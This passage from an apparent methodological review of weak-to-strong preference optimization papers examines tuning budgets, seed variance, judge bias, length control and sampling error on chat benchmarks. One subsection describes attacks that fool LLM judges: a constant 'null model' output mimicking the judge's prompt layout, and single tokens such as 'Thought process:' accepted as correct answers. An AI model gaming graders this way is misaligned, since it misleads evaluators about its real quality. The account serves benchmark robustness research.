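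Compute is not much of an obstacle to a wider search. Zhu and colleagues report that training a 7B model with WSPO takes 54 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. Even if DPO takes twice as long, they could have tested it with three values of $\beta$ at four learning rates in about a day.

### SimPO runs that collapsed

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues compare WSPO with SimPO. SimPO scores a response by the average log-probability of its tokens, multiplied by SimPO's own $\beta$, and trains the model to score the chosen response above the rejected one by at least a set margin. The weak model for WSPO was Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, trained with SimPO. The comparison uses Arena-Hard win rates judged by Qwen2.5-72B.

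| Training | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 50.3 |
| SimPO, $\beta=2.5$, margin $0.55\beta$ | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| SimPO, $\beta=10$, margin $0.30\beta$ | 26.5 | 3.5 |
| WSPO, $\gamma=0.5$ | 31.2 | 52.6 |

A model that won half of its comparisons before training and none afterwards has probably stopped writing usable text. The settings in the second row are almost the same as those Meng and colleagues used when SimPO raised Llama 3 8B Instruct from 22.3% to 33.8%. Zhu and colleagues also got gains from these settings, of 13 points on Llama 3 8B Instruct and 3 points on the 1B model. So something other than the settings probably went wrong with the two larger models in the table.

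The learning rate, which Zhu and colleagues don't report, is an obvious possible cause of the collapse. Too high a rate can make a model produce incoherent or endlessly repeated text. SimPO is especially prone to this because its loss has no reference model to limit how far the student moves from its starting point. Meng and colleagues list a small learning rate among the things that limit this movement. A mistake in the data or prompt format could also have caused the collapse.

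WSPO improved on the untrained models by 1.6 and 2.3 points, which is the informative comparison in this table. Its 52.6-point lead over SimPO on the 8B model does not show how the two methods compare when both work.

### Is easy tuning a merit in itself?

Zhu and colleagues have a reasonable reply to this criticism. They argue that SimPO is hard to tune and that WSPO has only one setting of its own, $\gamma$, whose effect is easy to understand. A method that works on the first attempt is useful to people who can't afford dozens of runs. Other researchers also try to reduce tuning. *ξ-DPO* (2026) replaces SimPO's two settings with one calculated from the data, and *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) adjusts its settings automatically during training.

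Weak supervision might also reduce the compute needed for tuning. Tuning a 1.5B model takes roughly a fifth of the compute needed to tune a 7B one, but with ordinary DPO, researchers can't count on the resulting settings to work for the larger model. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, the settings that gave the 0.6B and 1.7B models their best chat scores tended to be poor for the 4B, 8B and 14B models. WSPO transfers the small model's change in probabilities instead of its settings, which might avoid this problem.

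But WSPO also needs tuning. The small model needs its own DPO or SimPO run, the student still needs a learning rate and a number of epochs, and Zhu and colleagues used $\gamma$ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 in different experiments. The failed SimPO runs, three of which collapsed, cover only two combinations of settings, so they are also little evidence that WSPO is more stable. A better test would give each method the same number of randomly chosen settings and report how the best score improves with each additional try. If WSPO did well after two tries and DPO needed twelve, WSPO would save work, but that wouldn't show that it taught the strong model something it couldn't have learned without the weak one.

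### What the starting checkpoint leaves to gain

The same preference training can appear to help a lot or not at all, depending on the SFT stage before it. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this on base models from several families in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They first fine-tuned each model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of their prompts. For each of the other prompts, they paired a GPT-3.5 answer with one from the fine-tuned model and had GPT-4 choose the better, then ran DPO on these pairs. For most of the models, this gave a much higher win rate than SFT on GPT-3.5's answers alone, often by more than 10 points.

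They then skipped preference training and fine-tuned the same base models on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. These models matched or beat the ones trained with feedback. When GPT-4 supplied both the SFT answers and the preferences, DPO added little or nothing. Much of the apparent value of GPT-4's feedback had come from making up for GPT-3.5's weaker SFT answers.

GPT-4 was also the judge, so it may have favored students that imitated its style. The result was similar when Claude was the teacher, source of feedback and judge, but that test has the same weakness. Sharma and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to human feedback, since people often find it easier to recognize a good answer than to write one.

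Zhu and colleagues' experiment with Qwen2-7B-Base has the same mismatch. For SFT they used UltraChat, which Sharma and colleagues list among the datasets written by GPT-3.5, but their preference labels came from GPT-4. The SFT checkpoint scored 5.3% on Arena-Hard, no better than the 7.7% they report elsewhere for what appears to be the same base model without SFT. WSPO raised the checkpoint's score by 23.7 points to 29.0%, still well below the 39.7% that the developers' Instruct version scored before WSPO. When applied to that Instruct version, WSPO added 9.9 points. Better SFT might have provided a large part of the 23.7-point gain, and fine-tuning the base model on stronger answers would test this.

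Meng and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B show a similar pattern. The base model scored 3.3% on Arena-Hard after SFT on UltraChat, and SimPO raised that to 23.4%, about the same as the 22.3% the Instruct version scored without further training.

Later results on finished chat models are mixed. DPO added nothing to Qwen2-7B-Instruct in Zhu and colleagues' sweep, but it added 10 points to Llama 3 8B Instruct in Meng and colleagues' experiments. Preference training can therefore still improve a good starting checkpoint. The difference between the two results may be due to tuning or to training on the model's own answers. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* also found that differences between DPO variants were less clear on instruct models than on base models. None of these comparisons varied the source of the SFT answers, so they don't directly test Sharma and colleagues' explanation.

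The choice of base model also matters. Sharma and colleagues trained Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on preference pairs built from their own answers and from each other's, and the source of the pairs made little difference. Mistral reached 71.1% with its own pairs and 68.5% with Llama's, while Llama reached 45.0% with its own and 47.6% with Mistral's. A gain measured on one base model is therefore a poor guide to the gain on another, even at the same size.

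### What one run can show

Two runs with identical settings can end with different scores, because the random seed changes the order of the data and, in self-rewarding, the answers the model samples. In a weak-to-strong experiment, training the weak model adds more variation. A single run can show that a method can work or can fail, but a small difference between two single runs may come from the seeds.

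*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares 20 variants of DPO on a 1.5B model, with five seeds for each. Plain DPO averaged 49.76% on GSM8K, with a spread of 2.27 points across seeds, and no variant was significantly better. If the spread is a standard deviation, two single runs of the same method would differ by more than 6 points about one time in 20. An 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point advantage would require about nine runs of each method.

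These figures come from math questions and a small model, so chat benchmarks may vary more or less. If Arena-Hard and HH-RLHF scores varied by the same amount, differences between seeds could explain WSPO's 4-point lead over DPO on HH-RLHF, but not the 12.4-point gap on Arena-Hard between copying the weak model's change and copying the strong model's own change. The study behind these figures could also have missed variants that are slightly better than plain DPO. Because it made so many comparisons, it used a strict threshold for significance, and a variant would have needed a lead of roughly 6 points to pass.

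Picking the best of several training rounds by test score biases the reported score upward. If three rounds are equally good and each test score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 1.7 points too high on average. A method with only one round doesn't have this bias. The previous section compared MACPO with self-rewarding's best round, which slightly favors the baseline.

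### Equal tuning budgets

This bias grows with the number of settings tried. Meng and colleagues tuned their baselines more carefully than most, but their search ranges allow 12 combinations for DPO and 48 for SimPO. If all the settings were equally good and the random errors were again 2 points, reporting each method's best test score would give SimPO an advantage of about 1.2 points, which is as large as its lead over DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Its leads on the other three models were between 4.7 and 7.5 points, too large for this bias alone to explain.

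Other papers divide tuning effort differently. *Pre-DPO* (2025) first searches the methods' own settings at a fixed learning rate, then tries four learning rates with the best two settings. This takes 15 runs for DPO and up to 20 for SimPO. *InCo-DPO* (2025) trains its baseline on the model's own responses with the settings that Meng and colleagues recommend, but tries four learning rates for its new method. Borrowing settings is risky in a strong-only comparison because the two runs usually train on different data, though the borrowed settings may happen to suit the baseline.

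Mahadik and colleagues ranked the same nine settings on two preference datasets, keeping the SFT checkpoints and tests the same. For the 8B and 14B models, the best setting on one dataset was the worst on the other. So if a weak-to-strong run and a self-rewarding run use different responses, each needs its own search for settings, even though the student is the same.

Such a search doesn't have to train every candidate to the end. After about 30% of training, Mahadik and colleagues' rankings of settings already resembled the final ones, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.90 depending on model size. For the 4B model, the setting that led at that point also finished best, while the setting carried over from the 1.7B model was the worst. They ran one seed per setting, so the exact correlations are uncertain.

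Running 12 settings for 30% of the training and finishing only the best three would use as much compute as 5.7 full runs, slightly less than the six-value sweep of $\beta$ on Qwen2-7B-Instruct. It would also leave room to vary the learning rate. Repeating the chosen setting with a few new seeds, for both the weak-to-strong method and the method it is compared with, would show whether the lead is larger than the variation between runs.

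## Judges, reward models and benchmarks

Even with good tuning and repeated runs, results depend on how the answers are scored. Most weak-to-strong papers use another language model or a reward model as the scorer, and both can give higher scores for features unrelated to quality, such as length. If weak supervision happens to teach the features that raise scores, the measured gain from supervision grows even when the answers are no more useful.

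### From answers to a score

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts and Arena-Hard has 500 harder ones. The standard judge on both benchmarks is GPT-4 Turbo, which compares the tested model's answer with a stored answer from a fixed opponent. The opponent is also GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval and an older GPT-4 on Arena-Hard. On AlpacaEval, the judge gives a probability that the tested answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. On Arena-Hard, the judge compares the answers in both orders and picks one of five verdicts, from much better to much worse. A Bradley–Terry model then converts the verdicts into a win rate.

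A reward model scores one answer at a time, on a scale with no natural unit. Lyu and colleagues map each score to a range of 0 to 100 and report the average. Afzali and colleagues instead count how often the trained student's answer outscores the SFT model's, which ignores the size of the difference. A student whose answers score 0.1 higher than the SFT model's on 70% of prompts and 1 point lower on the rest would get 70%, although its average reward would be 0.23 lower. In one of their examples, about keeping a nature journal, the trained student's answer scores 15.44 and the SFT model's scores −7.88, which counts as one win, just as a lead of 0.01 would.

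Win rates have a similar problem, because a one-point gain reflects a larger improvement near 0% than near 50%. A weak model can improve a lot and still lose nearly every comparison with GPT-4. The Bradley–Terry model, on which DPO also relies, measures quality by the log-odds of winning, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The choice of scale affects the most informative experiment of Zhu and colleagues. Measured in percentage points, copying the strong model's own change gave 46% of the gain from copying the weak model's. In log-odds, the two gains are 1.30 and 2.05, so the share is 63%. Neither figure is right for every purpose, so the experiment gives only a rough estimate of how much of the gain comes from the weak model.

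### Controlling for length and style

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured how much a judge's preference for long answers can affect win rates. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%.

Their correction fits a statistical model to the judge's verdicts:

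$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\big(\theta+\phi\tanh(\Delta\ell/s)+\psi\,\delta_x\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the tested model's strength relative to the opponent, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the prompt. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with $\Delta\ell$ set to zero. For example, if $\phi=0.8$, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal answer has a 65% chance of winning, and the correction returns it to 50%. The correction narrowed the range for GPT-4 Turbo to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

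If training makes almost every answer longer, the data contain few short answers from which to estimate $\phi$, so the effect of length becomes hard to separate from the model's strength. The length correction can also take away credit for useful detail. Arena-Hard's style control works in a similar way but also adjusts for formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. Neither correction adjusts for tone, flattery or misplaced confidence.

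The table compares raw and length-controlled gains on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percentage points over the starting model. The ConG results come from *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*.

| Method and student | Raw gain | Length-controlled gain |
|---|---|---|
| WSPO, Qwen2-7B-Base | 21.0 | 15.2 |
| WSPO, Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 20.0 | 16.3 |
| WSPO, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| ConG, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 21.7 | 10.7 |
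| ConG, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 13.1 | 10.2 |

Length control removes half of ConG's gain on Qwen2.5 and about a fifth to a quarter of three other gains, but it increases the gain on Llama 3.1. The ConG team checked answer lengths only for the weak models, where contrastive decoding produced answers about as long as ordinary decoding, so the check doesn't show whether the strong student's answers stayed the same length. On Arena-Hard, style control cut ConG's gain on Qwen2.5 from 21.1 to 16.2 points and left the gain on Llama 3 about the same (18.1 and 18.9). Length and formatting therefore account for part of the reported gains, but most of the gains remain after these corrections.

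Zhu and colleagues report no style-controlled results for Arena-Hard, and they compare the weak model's change with the strong model's own change using only raw Arena-Hard rates. Some of the 12.4-point supervision gain in that experiment might therefore come from longer answers. The paper doesn't give the two students' average answer lengths, which would help to show whether it does.

### Answers that fool the judge

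Zheng, Pang and colleagues showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) that a model can score highly without answering the question. Their "null model" returned the same text for every question, yet it had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The text imitated the layout of the judge's instructions so that the judge misread where the answers began and ended, and the researchers used an automatic search to make it more effective. Rewording the judge's instructions and filtering out improbable text did not reliably stop the attack.

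*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) later found that judges can fail on much simpler text. Models grading answers against a reference often accepted a lone colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:" as a correct solution. Training a grader on such empty answers, marked as wrong, nearly eliminated the problem. Arena-Hard's developers released a second version in 2025, with new prompts and newer judges. These changes make the benchmark less dated but don't prevent deliberate attacks. WSPO and ConG both use the older version.

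There is no sign that any weak-to-strong student learned a trick like the null model's, which depended on knowing the layout of the judge's instructions. The near-zero scores of the collapsed SimPO runs suggest that judges also give low scores to ordinary gibberish. A more realistic worry is that preference training teaches students milder habits that judges overrate, such as writing longer answers and using a confident tone.

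### The judges that the papers chose

To save money, Zhu and colleagues replaced the standard judges with GPT-4o mini and repeated some comparisons with Qwen2.5-72B. The measured gains were similar under both judges. On Arena-Hard, WSPO's gain over SFT for Qwen2-7B-Base was 23.7 points with GPT-4o mini and 23.0 with Qwen2.5-72B, and for Qwen2-7B-Instruct it was 9.9 and 10.8. Qwen2.5-72B is from the same family as these students, but it gave Qwen2-7B-Instruct a lower starting score than GPT-4o mini did (34.4% against 39.7%), so there is no obvious sign of bias toward them. In any case, an equal bias toward all Qwen models would raise the scores before and after training by similar amounts and so have little effect on the gain.

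Absolute scores depend much more on the judge. Llama 3 8B Instruct, before any further training, scored 38.9% on Arena-Hard with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. With the standard judge, it scored 25.2% in the ConG experiments and 22.3% in those of Meng and colleagues. The sampling settings may also differ, but the gap of about 14 to 17 points is larger than many of the gains in these papers, which is another reason not to borrow a strong-only baseline from a different paper.

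Another weakness of the HH-RLHF evaluation is that Zhu and colleagues compared their students' answers with the dataset's preferred answers, some of which are very poor. One user asks how to copy someone's hard drive without their knowledge, and the preferred answer discusses whether unexpected things stop being unexpected if we expect them. Any relevant reply should beat that, so prompts like this one do little to separate a good student from a mediocre one.

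The sample answers also give a reason to check length, which this experiment does not control for. When asked whether it is possible to download a car, the DPO model answers no in about 40 words, and the WSPO model gives much the same answer in about 100. In the other sample, about the hard drive, both answers are one or two short sentences.

For MACPO, Lyu and colleagues used an OpenAssistant reward model with 6.9 billion parameters. They don't report average answer lengths for MACPO or the methods they compared it with, so length could account for some of its lead. When asked whether Bali is an interesting place to visit, in their sample question, MACPO gave an answer of about 115 words, while the next longest answer has 47 and self-rewarding's has 31. They also told GPT-4o to consider the "level of detail" in each answer when rating helpfulness.

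Length is less likely to explain the result on harmlessness. In the sample for that category, a user asks for the most hurtful thing one could say to someone, and MACPO's answer is shorter than self-rewarding's and avoids supplying insults. The instructions for human raters don't mention detail, yet the raters preferred MACPO to self-rewarding on helpfulness about as often as GPT-4o did. Longer answers may still have impressed them. Lyu and colleagues guarded against position bias by showing GPT-4o each pair in both orders and counting conflicting verdicts as a tie.

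Afzali and colleagues used one reward model for HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback and another for the TL;DR summaries. In the nature-journal example, the winning answer is a third as long as the losing one, which asks the user a series of questions instead of helping. So the reward model that scored this example doesn't simply give higher scores to longer text.

### Biases that favor one side

A bias matters most for the supervision gain when it raises the score of only the weak-to-strong run or only the strong-only baseline. Small supervisors may rely on length more than large ones, because length is an easy clue to which answer people preferred. A student trained on such labels would write longer answers and score well with a judge that favors length, which would make weak supervision look more useful than it is.

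Self-rewarding can also make answers longer, as Chen and colleagues found before they added a length penalty. A fair comparison needs the same length control on both sides. If only the self-rewarding run has a penalty, its raw win rate will suffer, while the weak-to-strong student can still benefit from longer answers.

A strong model that judges its own answers can also reinforce its own style. A benchmark judge from the same model family may score that style too highly and overstate the strong-only result, while an unrelated judge may score it too low and understate the result. Afzali and colleagues' setup avoids part of this problem because human-label and weak-label students train on the same response pairs. In MACPO, however, the weak teachers' text also gives the student a different style from that of a self-rewarding model.

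The judge may also be related to the model that produced the training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) tested students trained on synthetic data from several large models. Judges tended to favor students trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. The effect was much weaker in students trained with DPO than in those trained with SFT, probably because SFT copies a teacher's style more directly.

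In the WSPO experiments, GPT-4 labeled the preference data and GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, judged the students. This could favor any student trained on those labels over the SFT checkpoint, which was not. But the results agreed with those from Qwen2.5-72B, so the relationship between the two OpenAI models probably does not explain most of the gain.

### Sampling error

Even a perfect judge would give slightly different win rates on a different set of prompts. For a win rate $p$ on $n$ prompts, the standard error is

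$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Near 50%, this gives the following values. The last column is for a gap between two models, if their errors are independent.

| Prompts | Error of one win rate | 95% margin | Error of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | ±9.8 | 7.1 points |
| 500 (Arena-Hard) | 2.2 points | ±4.4 | 3.2 points |
| 805 (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 1.8 points | ±3.5 | 2.5 points |

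These figures are approximate because AlpacaEval averages probabilities and Arena-Hard uses graded verdicts. They are close to the errors that *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* reports for raw win rates, which are about 1.5 points on AlpacaEval and 2 to 3 points on Arena-Hard.

That paper reports errors of only 0.2 to 0.5 points for length-controlled win rates, which look too small for 805 prompts. The errors were probably calculated from the fitted model's predictions, which vary less between prompts than the judge's actual verdicts do. If so, they leave out the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients, and a 1-point lead in length-controlled win rate is much less secure than it looks.

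The next table applies the formula to gaps in the weak-to-strong papers. As a rule of thumb, a gap smaller than about twice its standard error could be due to chance in the choice of prompts.

| Comparison | Scores | Gap | Error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model's change against own change, Qwen2-7B-Base, Arena-Hard | 27.7 / 15.3 | 12.4 | 2.6 |
| Own change at $\gamma=0.1$ against DPO, same test | 15.3 / 11.2 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
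| WSPO against start, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, Arena-Hard | 49.6 / 39.7 | 9.9 | 3.1 |
| WSPO against DPO, Llama 3.1 8B, raw AlpacaEval | 44.1 / 41.2 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| ConG against Tao and Li's method, Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard | 61.2 / 52.0 | 9.2 | 3.1 |
| CW-PO against human labels, Qwen2.5-14B, DPO, HH-RLHF | 80.6 / 78.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

The last row assumes 500 test prompts. Afzali and colleagues say they sampled the HH-RLHF test set but don't give the sample size. All 18 scores for Qwen2.5-14B on HH-RLHF and TL;DR are multiples of 0.2, as they would be with 500 prompts.

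This kind of error cannot explain gaps of 9 points or more, though variation between training runs could. Smaller gaps are uncertain. Zhu and colleagues also cite a rise from 5.3% to 5.8% on Arena-Hard, a difference of two or three prompts out of 500, as part of their evidence that WSPO works for a model that handles images.

Two models usually find the same prompts easy or hard, so comparing them prompt by prompt is more precise. Let $b$ be the share of prompts on which only the first model wins and $c$ the share on which only the second does. The gap is $b-c$, and its standard error is

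$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With 500 prompts, $b=18\%$ and $c=12\%$, the 6-point gap has a standard error of 2.4 points, compared with about 3.2 if the errors were independent. A gap that large relative to its error would be fairly convincing. Researchers can calculate the error from the verdicts they already have for both models on every prompt.

When a judge compares two students directly, the same formula applies to wins and losses. MACPO's narrowest margin over self-rewarding, 44 wins and 18 losses on 100 prompts, is a gap of 26 points with a standard error of 7.4. A test with 100 prompts is therefore large enough to detect margins like MACPO's, but not a supervision gain of a few points. An 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point gap would require about 2,600 prompts if the models' results differ on 30% of them.

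### Tests that depend less on a judge

Zhu and colleagues tested WSPO on summary length, which a program can check. A summary earned full reward if it had 20 to 30 tokens and lost a point otherwise. They trained a 1.5B model on this reward with reinforcement learning, then used WSPO to transfer its change to a 7B model. They also trained a 7B model directly on the reward, which makes this one of the few tests with a proper strong-only baseline. WSPO did about as well as direct training, and somewhat better at low sampling temperatures. Length is an easy goal, so the result may not carry over to preferences that are harder to define.

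Effects are much smaller on tests with answer keys than on chat benchmarks. WSPO raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's average over five such tests from 65.5% to 66.6%. Most of that came from a 6-point rise on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, while its score on grade-school math hardly changed. ConG changed its two students' scores by less than 1 point on each of seven tests. By comparison, plain SFT on weak answers lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on grade-school math by 5.2 points. These results are good evidence that both methods preserve what the strong model knows, but they can't show whether the methods make its advice more helpful.

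IFEval would be a useful addition because its requirements resemble those of real requests, such as a word limit or a specific format. Gains on both IFEval and a chat benchmark would be stronger evidence that a weak-to-strong student had become better at following instructions.

People are still the most relevant judges of answers to open-ended questions, but they are prone to the same biases. To control for length, researchers could give both models the same word limit or compare only answers of similar length. The second option takes less work but may leave out the prompts on which the models differ most. Raters shouldn't know which model wrote which answer, and they should see the answers in random order. They also need enough time to check facts, because otherwise they may prefer a fluent answer that is wrong.

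Automatic judges from several unrelated developers are a cheaper alternative. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* repeated its evaluation with GPT-5, which scored both the original and the trained students about 5 points lower than GPT-4 Turbo had. ConG's length-controlled gains barely changed, going from 10.7 to 10.6 points on Qwen2.5 and from 10.2 to 10.3 on Llama 3. Both judges come from OpenAI, though. The raw gain on Qwen2.5 under GPT-5 was 21.3 points, again about twice the length-controlled gain, so length control was still necessary with the new judge.
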